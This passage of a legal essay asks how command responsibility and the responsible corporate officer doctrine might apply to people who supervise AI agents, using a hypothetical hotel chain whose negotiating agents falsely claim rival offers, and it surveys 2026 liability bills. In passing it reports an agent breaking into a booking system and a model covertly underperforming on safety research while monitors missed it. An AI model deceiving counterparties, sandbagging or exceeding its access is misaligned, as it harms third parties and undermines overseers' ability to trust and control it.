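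Such experiments could also help test Damaška's complaint about stigma. Researchers could tell one group that a court had convicted a general of murder as a superior, and another that the court had convicted the general of failing to supervise troops who committed murder, then ask both what they thought the general had done. If many in the first group said the general had wanted the victims dead, Robinson's distinction between principals and accessories would be doing little to protect negligent commanders from a reputation they do not deserve.

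## People who direct AI agents outside the armed forces

Command responsibility applies only to international crimes, such as genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. A manager whose AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction) cheat a supplier therefore cannot be liable under it, whatever the manager knew or ignored. For civilians who direct such agents, the doctrine can only be a model for new rules. American legislators could also draw on a line of US cases in which courts punished executives for what happened inside their companies.

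### The responsible corporate officer

Joseph Dotterweich was president of a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. The company shipped some drugs that were adulterated or misbranded, which is a crime under the federal food and drug law of 1938. The jury could not agree about the company but found Dotterweich guilty. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had shown that he knew anything was wrong with the drugs. The majority reasoned that the law could put the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Justices Murphy and Rutledge dissented, as they later did in Yamashita's case. Murphy objected that guilt is personal and that Dotterweich was not aware of doing anything wrong.

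The Court set out the rule more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. After the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about Baltimore, a company lawyer told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents. Park's fine was $250.

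Under this responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must prove that a violation occurred, that the officer's position gave them the authority and responsibility to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that they failed to do so. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the officer knew of the violation. If the officer claims to have been powerless to prevent or correct it, and there is evidence for this, prosecutors must disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. Park could delegate sanitation, but the trouble in Philadelphia was a warning to him that his system of delegation was not working.

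The responsible corporate officer doctrine is stricter than command responsibility because it does not require that the superior knew or should have known of the offence. Like command responsibility, it requires that the superior had the power to prevent or correct it. Shipping contaminated food is an offence whatever anyone intended, so a court does not need to find a guilty subordinate, the requirement that defeated most attempts to convict the drone's commander. A company president whose warehouse was run by robots would therefore be in the same position as Park.

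The law behind the $250 fine also allows up to a year in prison for a first offence, and punishment without knowledge is harder to accept when it means prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. Prosecutors did not allege that the two men knew about the contamination, though the trial judge found that they knew or should have known of the risk. The doctrine does not require such a finding, but it makes the sentences easier to defend.

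Courts apply the doctrine under particular statutes that protect the public, mainly from unsafe food and medicines. No such statute makes an executive criminally liable for an AI agent's deception in a negotiation.

### Two hundred purchasing agents

Suppose a manager at a hotel chain runs 200 AI agents that negotiate prices with suppliers. The agents all have the same instructions and use the same model, which the chain rents from an outside developer. On Monday a log shows that one agent sent a supplier a message falsely claiming that a rival had offered a lower price, and that the supplier cut its price in response. The manager reads the log and does nothing, and by Friday ten agents have sent similar messages.

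Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and no person had one, so again there is no complete crime for a superior to answer for. The suppliers may still have a claim against the hotel chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But making the company pay does not settle whether the manager did anything wrong. To see how far the doctrine would help with that question, suppose a legislature wrote the doctrine's three elements into a rule for people who supervise agents, but dropped the requirement of an underlying crime.

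#### Who had effective control

The manager decides what the agents buy, how much they may spend, and whether anyone checks their messages before they go out. The manager can also stop any or all of the agents. The developer controls the model and can retrain it or withdraw it from every customer at once. The manager can therefore stop the false messages at the hotel chain but cannot remove their cause. The developer may be able to remove it, but will not know about it unless somebody reports it.

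International tribunals accept that more than one person can be a superior at the same time, and they ask whether each had the material ability to prevent the conduct. The manager clearly had that ability, because switching the agents off on Monday would have prevented everything that followed.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also places responsibility on the customer, but for a different reason. The paper describes an agent as software that sends requests to a language model, receives recommendations and acts on them with its tools. Because that software can reject the model's recommendations, the paper argues that responsibility lies "downstream" of the model, and ultimately with the agent's owner. This is a fair point about the hotel chain, which did not have to let unchecked messages reach its suppliers. But it lets the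 developer off too lightly, because a customer can reject a false message only if there is some way to tell that it is false, and the developer may have seen the same fault in its own tests.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry in *Operational Agency* that an agent's autonomy will protect everyone around it from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sets up further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and knew of no infringement. An attempt to hold the user vicariously liable, meaning responsible for what the agents did, can fail if the user had no "right and ability to supervise" them.

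That argument might protect the hotel manager up to Monday morning. After that, the manager knew of a specific deception, and someone who can read the agents' logs and stop them is able to supervise them. A manager who had bought a service without logs or an off switch would have a better defence, as might a commander who released a weapon that nobody could recall. The argument therefore favours people who give up control, and so does Park's defence of powerlessness unless courts also ask who chose the arrangement that left the officer powerless.

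#### What gave notice

If one of 200 human buyers lies to a supplier, the manager learns little about the other 199. The agents, however, are copies of one model working from one set of instructions, so Monday's log is evidence about all of them. It does not prove that they will all do the same, because they deal with different suppliers and draw on different records, and something unusual in one conversation may have produced the false claim. But the manager could not know that without looking into it, and the log was alarming enough to justify an inquiry, which is the test the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges applied to General Strugar. The manager should also have checked the instructions, because if they told every agent to get the lowest price by any available argument, the manager's own wording may have caused the false claim.

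It is hard to blame the manager for the first message, since nobody had warned them about these agents before Monday, but Blycha and colleagues would disagree. They argue that, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, anyone deploying agents "knows or ought to know" that this kind of harm can happen. In negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about, so on their view an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. They extend the argument to company directors who do not realise that their staff are using agents, because directors have a duty to keep themselves informed.

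This is a strong argument for making the company pay compensation, but a weak one for punishing a person. News that another firm's agents have misbehaved mostly provides knowledge of the general situation, unless that firm used the same model for similar work. The Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges did not consider such general knowledge enough.

#### Which measures were open

The manager had several options on Monday.

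| Step | Would it have prevented the later messages? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the one agent | No. The other 199 run on the same model. | Almost none |
| Stop all 200 agents | Yes | Purchasing halts |
| Block any mention of a rival's offer unless a matching offer is on file | Probably, for this kind of claim | Some technical work, and a few honest messages held up |
| Have a person approve messages that mention rivals | Mostly, if the person checks the files | Staff time |
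| Go back to the previous version of the model | Only if the fault arrived with the new one | Loss of any improvements |
| Report the log to the developer | Probably not by Friday, though it might help other customers | Almost none |

Shutting down the one agent achieves almost nothing as a disciplinary measure, because a manager who deletes it and starts another copy has the same 200 agents as before. By contrast, an army that removes a violent soldier has one fewer violent soldier.

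Under the Bemba appeal judgment, a court must name the step a superior should have taken, which is easy here. The manager should have blocked unsupported claims about rivals, and stopped all the agents if the block could not be ready that day. The manager should also have searched the older logs for similar messages and told the supplier the truth, since a superior's duty includes dealing with past harm.

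A manager who did this and still missed two cleverly worded messages would have a good defence. This manager would have no defence after doing nothing for four days. That may be true even under the stricter test that Article 28(b) of the Rome Statute sets for civilian superiors, because the manager had read the log and disregarded it.

### How many agents one person can supervise

The prosecution's case is easier in this example because the manager happened to see the log. In an army company of about 200 soldiers, much of what the commander knows comes from lieutenants and sergeants who see the soldiers every day. A manager of 200 agents may have nobody in between to report what the agents do.

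Suppose each agent conducts 30 negotiations a day, for a total of 6,000. A manager who spends eight hours a day reading them, at two minutes each, will get through 240, or 4 per cent. If ten of the week's negotiations each contain one false message, and the manager picks what to read at random, the chance of seeing at least one of those messages is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34 per cent.

Software engineers already direct AI agents that write more code than one person can read. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude as it translated Bun, a software project of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, while someone reading a line every second for eight hours would finish fewer than 29,000, so the supervisor has to rely on automated tests. This can work well for a translated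 program because the tests show whether the new version behaves like the old one. A negotiation seldom has such a clear right answer, although a computer can easily check whether a rival's offer exists.

Agents also leave far better records than soldiers do. A commander never has a transcript of what was said on patrol, but the manager can have every message the agents sent. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule, information counts as notice once it is available to the superior, even if unread. Applied literally, the rule would put the manager on notice of all 30,000 negotiations in the week. The International Criminal Court's "should have known" test suits agents better, because a court can ask what a reasonable search of the logs would have turned up.

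The manager could use other software to do the reading, or have the agents report on their own work, but either may mislead. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the agents it checks, especially if both run on the same model.

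Managers who are deceived despite a sensible reporting system should have a defence, as commanders do, but they should have to do more to qualify for it. A commander often has no choice but to believe a lieutenant, whereas a manager can usually compare a sample of an agent's summaries with the original messages. A manager who relied on the summaries without ever checking any has done little to supervise the agent.

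The hotel manager may not have chosen to run 200 agents alone. If an executive cut the purchasing team from twelve people to one and refused to pay for monitoring, the executive is responsible for much of the failure. A court might treat the executive as it treated Park, who was several levels above the warehouse but had the authority to change a system that he had reason to think was failing.

### The proposals of 2026

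Several American proposals would decide who pays when an agent causes harm, and they differ in how much this depends on what that person or company knew. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, although experts say existing American law may not cover agents that go rogue. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who will pay.

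Under existing law, victims in most of these lawsuits would have to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if judges consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care in testing, releasing or monitoring its system, although nobody has settled what reasonable practice is. Anat Lior, another law professor, thinks the opacity of AI systems need not defeat such claims, because a court can infer fault from the fact that a driverless car ran a red light, without examining the software. A false statement about a rival's offer might support a similar inference, but it would not show whether the developer or the manager was at fault.

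#### Liability without knowledge

The strictest rule is in the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than a billion dollars of property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

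The bill exempts independent companies that deploy the models and people who use them, though they would remain liable under other laws. Its stated reason is that they have little ability to test a model and could not absorb or insure against losses on such a scale. Burgess takes nearly the opposite view, that responsibility rests with the owner of the agent. The exemption makes sense for catastrophes, which developers are better placed to prevent and pay for. But a company that read and ignored clear warnings about its agents would owe nothing under the bill even if a hundred people died, and the victims would have to sue it for negligence instead.

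The draft SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives put forward in late 2026, is not limited to catastrophes. It would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They mention no requirement that the developer knew of the danger. A rule about unintended actions can hardly depend on intent, but it could still require negligence, in which case a developer whose tests had revealed nothing might not be liable. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also promised civil penalties for violations and said that states could adopt stronger protections.

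The suppliers in the example are third parties, and nobody intended the false messages, so this rule seems meant for victims like them. But they would sue the developer, not the manager who read the log. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also targets developers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm.

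Mukherjee and Chang recall that a Roman master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered a slave to make. When a slave did other business with a fund the master had provided, creditors could recover only up to the value of the fund. Both rules applied whether or not the master had been careless. A modern equivalent might limit a company's liability to the budget it had given its agents, unless it had ordered the act. This would be simple to apply, but it would encourage companies to give small budgets to agents that could do great harm.

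#### Liability for faulty products

Other bills treat the AI model as a product. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let victims and attorneys general sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together, with each one's share depending on its contribution to the harm. Whether an AI model is defective would depend partly on its human control mechanisms and its testing before release. This bill could make the hotel chain liable as a deployer, based on the system's design rather than what the manager knew on Monday. Knowledge may still matter in failure-to-warn claims, since a company can warn only of dangers that it knows of or could have discovered.

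The European Union has moved in the same direction. Axios reports that, from December 2026, a directive on product liability will make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective AI software. But the directive protects individuals, mainly against injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help a supplier that had sold its towels too cheaply. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls to fill the resulting gaps.

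#### Liability for what someone should have prevented

The rules closest to command responsibility depend on foresight. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Once the hotel chain's manager had read the first false message, the chain could hardly deny that more were foreseeable. California goes further and alleges actual knowledge in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

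Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Hawley had argued for such liability at a Senate hearing the day before, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

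Axios describes an Australian case in which a man asked his agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly got him one by breaking into the booking system and removing someone else. American law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but a person who only asked for a place in the class did not intend that. An offence for operators would therefore add little if it required the same intention. If it punished operators who ignored warnings that their agents were breaking into systems, it would in effect be command responsibility. An offence that required neither intention nor ignored warnings would cover the man in the Australian case. It would also be harsher than the responsible corporate officer doctrine, unless it kept that doctrine's defence of powerlessness.

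Mukherjee and Chang would still require human fault but change how courts look for it. They propose examining how a system pursues goals, how it predicts consequences and what safeguards it has, then tracing those features to the people who chose them. The safeguards are the most useful of these. If the purchasing system had no check on claims about rivals' offers, somebody decided to do without one or never thought about it. An agent's ability to predict a supplier's reaction is very weak evidence of what its manager foresaw.

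Blycha and colleagues want each agent listed on a public register that ties it to an identified legal person and allows its authority to be revoked. They regard strict liability for deployers as an open question, but warn that without a system like the register, liability would be unmanageable and discourage companies from using agents. A register would make it easier to identify the superior, but would not help decide whether that superior had done enough.

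The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, recommends that Congress create duties to monitor AI systems after release and to report and respond to the harm they cause. It also recommends that the law assign liability to a responsible person or company when a model acts without human oversight. If those duties applied to the hotel chain, it would have breached them by failing to respond to Monday's log, and the suppliers would not have to prove that any agent had committed a crime.
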